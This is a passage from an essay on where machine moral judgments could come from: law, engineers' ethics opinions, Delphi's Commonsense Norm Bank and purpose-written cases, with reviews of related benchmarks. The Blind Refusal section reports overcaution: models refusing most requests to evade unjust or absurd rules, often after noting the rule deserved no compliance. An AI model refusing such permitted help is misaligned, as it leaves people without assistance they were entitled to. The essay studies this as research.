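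Neither group tested legality. Adding it would be awkward under the theory that Yu and colleagues used, because that theory treats respect for authority as part of morality. Someone who thinks that disobeying a legitimate rule is itself disrespectful could then count every crime as a small moral wrong, much as some philosophers did with Rhea's crime.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models mix up different kinds of value. The researchers started with 17 sentences about acts that ranged from very bad to very good, such as selling fake cancer medicine and donating a kidney to a stranger. They wrote four versions of each sentence with different numbers of grammatical mistakes, and four more that mentioned an irrelevant object at different prices. For example, the kidney donor notices a watch on the nurse's wrist that is worth $25 in one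 version and $7,500 in another. This gave two sets of 68 sentences in which morality was almost unrelated to grammar or price.

People rated morality and grammar separately. About 41 people rated each sentence in the first set on each scale, and the correlation between their moral and grammatical ratings was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many models did not separate the two. The table shows how closely some models' ratings of grammar and price followed what they were supposed to measure, and how closely they followed human moral ratings.

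| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with human moral ratings | Price ratings: with real prices | Price ratings: with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

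When rating grammar from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. Its price ratings followed the morality of the act more closely than the price of the object.

Cho and colleagues tested whether the model was reacting to unusual sentences, since bad grammar and terrible deeds are both fairly rare in print. They chose versions that were equally predictable to the model at each level of grammar, and its moral and grammatical ratings were still correlated at 0.40. When they reversed the part of its internal activity that tracked morality, its ratings of grammar and price became more accurate, which suggests that moral information had been interfering with them. The confusion was already present before developers trained the models to follow instructions.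 Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from ordinary language, where "good" describes deeds, meals and sentences alike. They found it in some smaller proprietary models but did not see it in the ratings of large ones.

They did not test legality, and the result may not transfer to it. Moral value distorted the models' ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price hardly affected their moral ratings, which stayed close to people's, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. If legality behaved like price, a model might wrongly rate letting a stranger drown as illegal but would still rate its morality correctly. A designer who wants a model to learn morality from law has the opposite worry, that the model will rate Rhea's disposal as immoral because it is illegal. That could well happen, since law and morality overlap in ordinary text far more than morality and the price of watches do.

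A test on the same pattern would be simple to build. Researchers could describe acts such as safe waste disposal, poisoning a stream and lying to a friend, state in half the versions that the act is legal and in the other half that it is a crime, and ask for separate ratings of wrongness and legality. A good model's legality ratings would change with the stated law, but its wrongness ratings would change little. No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to do this.

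*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) is perhaps the closest test. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule. Some rules were fair, while others came from an illegitimate authority, were unjust or absurd, were applied unfairly, or warranted an exception. They sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The models helped with only 24.6 percent of requests to evade a rule that did not deserve compliance, and with 4.2 percent of requests to evade a fair one.

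Danger doesn't fully explain the refusals. Models refused 59.6 percent of the time in cases that needed no independently dangerous knowledge. In 57.5 percent of the requests about bad rules, models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance, and many then refused anyway. The 57.5 percent figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the language model used to classify the responses overcounted such discussion. More permissive models were not necessarily better at distinguishing bad rules from fair ones. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of requests about bad rules, but also with a third of those about fair ones.

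Annotators who use models should ask them for moral judgments rather than infer those judgments from refusals. A model may refuse because its developer wants it to be cautious about helping people break rules. That caution defers to the rule's authority and does not imply that breaking the rule is immoral. A designer who labelled an act "wrong" whenever a model refused to help with it would reproduce the 180 false alarms. However, Pattison and colleagues did not set out to compare illegality with immorality. Many of their rules came from landlords, schools and employers, and they recorded whether breaking each rule was legal but did not divide their main results that way.

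*Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) tests models on both legality and moral judgment, but uses different acts for each. A model gets full marks on legality for recognising that laws differ between countries on, for example, growing cannabis at home. The morality questions include whether it is okay to kill someone. A model could do well on both and still treat growing cannabis as morally wrong wherever it is illegal.

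### Can a test do without outside moral judgments?

Some of these tests don't require asking anyone a moral question. A program could count the countries that forbid an act, or search a statute for the word "knowingly". This would sort rules into groups, but it wouldn't show which group is moral. Suppose a visitor from a species without morality found that human legal systems share a few dozen prohibitions and differ on thousands of others. The pattern would be real, but she might explain it by trade, conquest or the influence of Rome. To conclude that the shared rules are the moral ones, she would need to know something about what humans think is wrong. People who propose comparing countries' laws skip this step because they already know that murder will be among the shared prohibitions.

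Judges' own remarks are the best evidence that moral labels can come from within the courts. In *Yania*, the court wrote that Bigan had a moral duty to attempt a rescue, and a machine could learn from that judgment without any survey. But the judges did not derive the duty from a statute or precedent, which is why they had to call it moral, and only evidence from the public can show whether most people agree with them.

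It therefore seems that no test can be validated from law alone, but validating one may take only a small number of outside judgments. Suppose that comparing countries keeps 140 of the 300 illegal acts, and that the panel would think 100 of those 140 wrong. The designer could apply the same test to a much larger collection with the same proportions and audit 100 of the acts it keeps. She should find about 71 that people think wrong, give or take 9, compared with about 40 in an unsorted sample of 100. She would then know roughly how far to trust the test on the rest of the collection without asking anyone about those acts. A few hundred answers could make a very large body of law more usable, as long as the audited acts resemble the others.

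Legal acts take more work to check. An audit of 100 of them would turn up about 11 that people think wrong, and no prohibition or conviction would help a researcher find more. To identify wrongs such as lying to a friend or failing to throw someone a rope, she has to ask people about the act itself.

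## Collections of moral judgments made outside the courts

Some collections record people's answers to moral questions about particular acts. Engineers ask a professional board what they owe a client, and strangers on the internet ask each other who was in the wrong in a family quarrel. Because these questions are explicitly moral, nobody has to infer from a "guilty" verdict that an act was wrong. To compare these collections with law, a designer needs to know who judges, what is at stake, whether the judges give reasons and which cases are included.

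### The engineers' board

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, has a Board of Ethical Review. According to NSPE's *Easy Access to Everything Ethics* (2020), the board has published opinions on the profession's hardest ethical questions since 1958, and had published more than 600 by 2020. Each opinion contains facts, questions, the board's analysis and its conclusions, much like a court judgment.

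The board also reasons from its own earlier cases. In an opinion on NSPE's website about an engineer's use of artificial intelligence, it returned to a case about engineers who sign and seal documents prepared with computer-aided design. In that case the board had seen the first drawing programs as only an improvement in drafting, but it was worried enough about later programs to want assurances about the engineer's own part in the work.

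McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, used engineering cases of this kind to build a program called SIROCCO. An intensional definition states the conditions for falling under a term; for example, a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides. An extensional definition lists the things the term covers. McLaren argues that nobody can define a principle such as "protect the public" intensionally in a way that lets a machine deduce what to do, because the principle is too abstract to apply directly to the facts of a case. But experts who explain a decision often say which facts made a principle relevant, and enough of those explanations together form an extensional definition of the principle.

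Suppose an engineer inspects a block of flats for an owner who has asked her to keep the report confidential, and she finds wiring that could start a fire. The board writes that the duty to protect the public applied because she knew of a danger that the tenants didn't know about, and that the duty of confidentiality applied because the owner had asked for secrecy. A program that stores these links between facts and duties can use them when another engineer finds a cracked support under a footbridge and the contractor wants him to keep quiet. Because the same kinds of facts triggered the duties, the program can suggest both duties and the earlier opinion, even though the two cases share almost no vocabulary.

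To test whether the links helped, McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version without them and with a program that searched the full text of the cases. SIROCCO was better than both at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem. This is some of the best evidence that written reasons are worth keeping, since the information that helped the program came from the experts' explanations rather than their conclusions.

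SIROCCO leaves the decision to a person. For the engineer at the footbridge, it would identify safety and confidentiality as relevant and retrieve earlier cases in which the board dealt with them. The reason model would instead be used to determine which of the two must take priority.

*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a newer system that uses language models to do much of the reading, and demonstrates it on the board's AI case. The system extracted more than 130 items from the case, including the people involved, their obligations, and what they did and in what order. A user corrected the results after each pass. The system identified a tension between efficiency and competence, and listed five things the engineer could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. Nay's data on fiduciaries included no such alternatives, and a machine that has to act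 needs examples of what a better action would have been.

*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) reports two evaluations of its system. Searching by these components recovered more of the precedents that boards had cited than comparing the text of sections did. Evaluators trained in engineering also found each of the system's five ways of presenting a case helpful. Both results concern how well the system supports someone who already accepts the board as an authority. They would not give an engineer who thought the board too soft on clients a reason to trust its decisions.

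### Rules of the trade

Professional codes share the malum prohibitum problem, since some of the conduct they forbid may be wrong only because a rule forbids it. NSPE's catalogue lets users search 42 subject areas, including sustainable development, advertising and unfair competition. One rule on advertising could cover both an engineer who claims a qualification he doesn't have and one whose honest advertisement is more boastful than his colleagues like. The first deceives people who may rely on his claim, but it's hard to see whom the second has wronged.

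Rules on competition can be worse. Suppose a profession forbids its members to undercut one another's fees, saying this protects the public from rushed work. It may, but it also keeps fees high for the people who wrote the rule. The licence for braiding hair raised the same difficulty. A program like SIROCCO would link facts to the fee rule just as it links them to the duty to protect the public, so a moral learner would still have to separate the rules that reflect moral judgment from those that serve the profession.

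Engineers are probably the right people to ask about technical matters, since most members of the public don't know how carefully an engineer ought to check a design that software produced. But a board of engineers is judging other engineers, and its view of what an engineer owes a rival, or a client who can't pay, could differ a good deal from what clients think.

The board's opinions are also meant as guidance, so it can take the facts as given and go straight to the ethics. Other professional bodies punish their members. *Canary in the Mine* (2025), for example, surveys disciplinary complaints to the order that regulates engineers in Quebec. When engineers can lose their livelihoods, someone has to prove what they did, and they have good reason to dispute it or admit to something less serious. Disciplinary records will therefore have some of the faults of court records, including findings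 of "not proved" that look like approval.

### Scruples and the Commonsense Norm Bank

No board of experts rules on everyday moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to skip a sister's birthday, so researchers have turned to the internet for judgments. The Delphi model came out of this work and was trained on 1.7 million moral judgments. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) call this collection the Commonsense Norm Bank and describe it as a "moral textbook" for machines.

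They built the Norm Bank from five existing datasets, which Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, describe:

| Dataset | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ETHICS | Clear-cut scenarios that people labelled ethical or unethical under one of five schools of ethics |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts, with labels for whether they are offensive and whom they target |
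| Scruples | Personal anecdotes, and "dilemmas" that pair two actions |
| Social-Chem-101 | Rules of thumb, each with an action and a judgment of it |
| Moral Stories | Seven-sentence stories, each with a moral and an immoral action |

Scruples draws on a forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict of their own and ask readers whether they behaved badly. The forum covers matters that courts never see, such as lies to friends and missed weddings. It also has its own selection effect, because people post when they are unsure whether they did wrong or when they want strangers to take their side. Someone who has done something obviously wrong, such as emptying a grandmother's bank account, is unlikely to ask. Readers also hear only one side of the quarrel, from someone with an interest in the answer.

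Delphi learned from the dilemmas, in which annotators chose the less ethical of two actions. A forced choice like this only ranks the two actions. If they are arriving ten minutes late and forgetting to return a call, annotators have to pick one as less ethical even if nobody minds either. Prison sentences had a similar limit, since they were more useful for ranking crimes than for measuring how wrong each one is.

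The five datasets are also not fully independent. Talat and colleagues note that all of them come at least partly from Reddit, and that the forum "Am I the Asshole" supplies all or much of three. Agreement among those three may therefore partly reflect their shared source.

### What Delphi learned

Delphi is built on a language model that had already learned to answer commonsense questions. It takes a short description of a situation and returns a judgment. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. When Jiang and colleagues tested it on situations from the Norm Bank that it hadn't seen, it was correct 92.8 percent of the time, against 60.2 percent for GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2020.

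They concluded that language models need explicit moral teaching. That conclusion now looks weaker, because the general-purpose models that Cho and colleagues tested gave moral ratings close to people's. However, the acts they rated ranged from very bad to very good, which makes agreement easier.

The 92.8 percent needs some care too. According to Talat and colleagues, crowd workers assessed whether judgments generated by a model were plausible, with three workers for each judgment and the majority deciding. If a share p of people would accept a judgment, and the three workers answer independently, the chance that at least two of them accept it is

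3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.6 this is about 0.65, so a judgment that four people in ten would reject still has roughly a two in three chance of counting as correct. "Plausible" is also a weak standard, because a worker might find either answer plausible on a question that divides people, such as whether to report a friend for cheating.

The training itself need not hide disagreement. Talat and colleagues presume that Delphi learns by making a quantity like this one as small as possible:

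L = −Σ log p(j<sub>n</sub> | s<sub>n</sub>)

Each s<sub>n</sub> is a situation, j<sub>n</sub> is the judgment that a person wrote for it, and p is the probability the model assigns to that judgment. If 100 people judge one situation and 70 of them call it wrong, L is smallest when the model assigns "wrong" a probability of 0.7. The model's output could then show that people are divided. Delphi instead returns one answer, which leaves out the judgments of the other 30 people. Courts publish the losing argument along with the winning one, which is why Gray's dissent in *Riggs v. Palmer* survived.

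### Soy milk and coffee

Talat and colleagues' most damaging criticism here is that much of what Delphi learned isn't moral at all. For example, Delphi labels drinking soy milk when allergic to soy as bad. That is sound medical advice, but the drinker wrongs nobody. Delphi also outputs "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, presumably because of that church's historical prohibition.

They trace part of the problem to the word "should". Whether I should do my homework can depend on what I want, what I am trying to achieve, or what the rules require, and they count only the last as an ethical question. Even that seems too broad, since a school's rules may have no more moral content than a permit scheme. The Moral Choice Machine's questions had the same ambiguity, which may be another reason for its strange answers.

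In some of Delphi's showcase answers, throwing a ball is okay, throwing a metal ball is dangerous and throwing a meatball is rude. These answers are sensible, but they apply different standards. The mixture is fairly harmless here because the words "dangerous" and "rude" show which standard was applied, and a designer could sort the answers by them. It becomes harmful when the answer is just "it's bad", as it was for the soy milk, or when someone reduces every answer to good or bad to make training easier.

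So the separation problem also arises outside law. A model trained on court outcomes may treat a missing permit as a moral offence, and a model trained on the Norm Bank may make the same mistake about an allergy. The problem is probably easier to fix in crowd judgments, because a designer can go back and ask people whether the drinker has wronged anyone, but can't ask a judge who ruled in 1889. Liga and colleagues similarly had their annotators rate moral and other standards separately.

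Short descriptions can also be ambiguous. One of Delphi's test phrases was "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which could mean that the cheeseburger was the weapon or that the victim was eating it. Even clear text may mislead. Talat and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read about them than when they had to act in virtual reality. A court opinion like the one in *Yania v. Bigan* takes pages to describe where the trench was, how deep the water was and who said what to whom, whereas most phrases in the Norm Bank leave the reader to guess such details.

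### Whose average?

Jiang and colleagues wrote that their data represent diverse judgments, from people of any age, gender or background, but also that the judgments mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of the United States in this century. Talat and colleagues found no evidence for the claim of diversity. The underlying datasets came largely from white North American annotators, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. Nay's complaint that survey researchers decide whose views count and how to merge them applies fully to these data.

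Talat and colleagues go further and reject the idea of getting ethics from an average. They argue that people work out ethics through debate and dissent, and that a snapshot of opinion can't replace that process. They also deny that Delphi merely describes what people think, because a system that answers questions with "it's wrong" is telling people what to do, whatever its makers intended. The public had sent Delphi's demo more than four million questions by the time Jiang and colleagues revised their paper.

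How much this matters depends on which of the three meanings of "society's moral judgments" a designer has in mind. An average is a good summary of popular morality if the sample is fair and the machine presents the result as a description of opinion, such as "Most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong." The objection is much stronger against anyone who wants to know what a community would conclude after deliberation. Jiang and colleagues partly accept this. They present Delphi as only the bottom half of Rawls's reflective equilibrium, since it has people's opinions but no procedure for rejecting any of them.

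Courts have something like that procedure, since the losing side can appeal and a later court can overrule the decision. But few people argue a case and even fewer judge it, so the result can hardly be called the outcome of a public debate. If Talat and colleagues are right about what ethics requires, neither the crowd's average judgment nor the court's ruling is enough.

### Cases written for the purpose

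A designer can also write the cases herself and pay people to judge them, which is close to what Caputo proposes. Such a collection is structured like case law, with facts, verdicts and perhaps reasons, but it contains no law.

Its great advantage is that the designer controls the facts of each case. Suppose a company runs an assistant that helps tenants write to their landlords, and a man asks it to say that the damp in his flat has made his daughter ill. The designer varies whether the illness is real or invented, whether the landlord has ignored earlier letters, and whether the tenant owes rent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. She shows each version to 30 people, 240 in all, and asks whether it would be wrong for the assistant to write the letter.

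Suppose the illness is invented. If the landlord has ignored earlier letters, 60 percent of people say the assistant would do wrong, and if he hasn't, 80 percent do. The landlord's conduct is then worth 20 percentage points. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 60) ≈ 0.16

or 16 points, so she would want a bigger panel before relying on the figure. But she knows that nothing else differed between the versions. A researcher with court records can hardly ever know this, because landlords who ignore letters probably differ from other landlords in a dozen ways, and so do the tenants who sue them.

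She can also choose which cases to include, so settlements and appeals don't determine the selection. She can include plenty of easy cases, which courts mostly don't decide, and she can describe Rhea's waste disposal once as a crime and once as legal, to see whether the law changes anybody's judgment.

Her versions can leave out facts that a real dispute would include. Three features with two values each are manageable, but ten would give 1,024 versions, so she has to choose the features and so decide beforehand what might matter morally. If it never occurs to her that the daughter might read the letter, no version will mention it. Real disputes keep producing facts that nobody thought of, as with the barber in Bologna. A language model is a doubtful substitute, for the reason Caputo concedes.

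Once the panel has judged the cases, the assistant can use them as precedents by finding those most like a new request and deciding consistently with them. As with the flooded kitchen and the heart attack, a program that matches on wording may choose the wrong comparison. The designer can test the precedents by holding back some of the judged cases and having the assistant decide them twice, once from a written rule such as "do not help users deceive others" and once from the remaining precedents. If the assistant comes closer to the panel's answers with the precedents, they convey the panel's view better than the rule does, though the test can't show whether that view is a good one.

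### What each could correct

The table puts the sources side by side.

| Source | Who judges | What is at stake | Are there reasons? | Which cases get in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Judges and juries, who must apply the law | Money, liberty, sometimes life | In opinions, mostly on appeal | Disputes that someone pursued and nobody settled |
| Engineers' board | Members of the profession | Guidance for engineers | Yes, with links to the code | Questions that engineers find tricky |
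| Scruples dilemmas | Paid annotators | Nothing for the annotators | No | Pairs of actions, with a forum as a main source |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Crowd workers, mostly American | Nothing for the workers | Some rules of thumb | Everyday situations, many from the same forum |
| Cases written for the purpose | Whoever the designer recruits | Usually nothing for the panel | If she asks for them | Whatever she thinks of |

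Crowd judgments could cover matters missing from the legal record, such as lying to a friend or leaving a rope where it lies. They can also help identify acts that the law prohibits but that aren't wrong, such as Rhea's offence. Professional boards could clarify legal standards that courts leave vague. Most judges, for example, have little idea what "reasonable care" means in bridge design until an engineer explains it. Cases written for the purpose could supply the easy disputes that settlement keeps out of court decisions, along with comparisons in which only one fact changes.

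Court decisions also have advantages over these collections. A court hears the other party, which readers of "Am I the Asshole" never do, and it tests the evidence. It also looks at professions from outside, so a judge may be less persuaded than a board of engineers by a rule that keeps engineers' fees up. People also answer differently when the answer has consequences for them. An annotator can say in a few seconds that a tenant should keep his flat, and she will never meet the landlord who needs the rent. A judge who says so has to enforce it and be ready to say the same in the next case like it. That gives judges a reason to think about consequences that annotators can ignore, though it doesn't make judges wiser.

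Judges' written reasons may be the most useful part of court decisions to add to these collections. Suppose a designer finds 200 disputes in which the court and a panel disagree. She could show the panel what the judge wrote and ask again. In some disputes people would change their minds, perhaps because they hadn't considered the other party or the effect on later cases. They would have learned something from the opinion that a machine could learn too. In others they would read that the claim was a year late, or that a higher court had left the judge no choice, and keep their original view. She could then use the panel's verdict as the moral label and treat the court's as a fact about the law. She would have to watch for people who change their answer simply because a judge is an authority, for example by showing part of the panel the same reasons without saying who wrote them.
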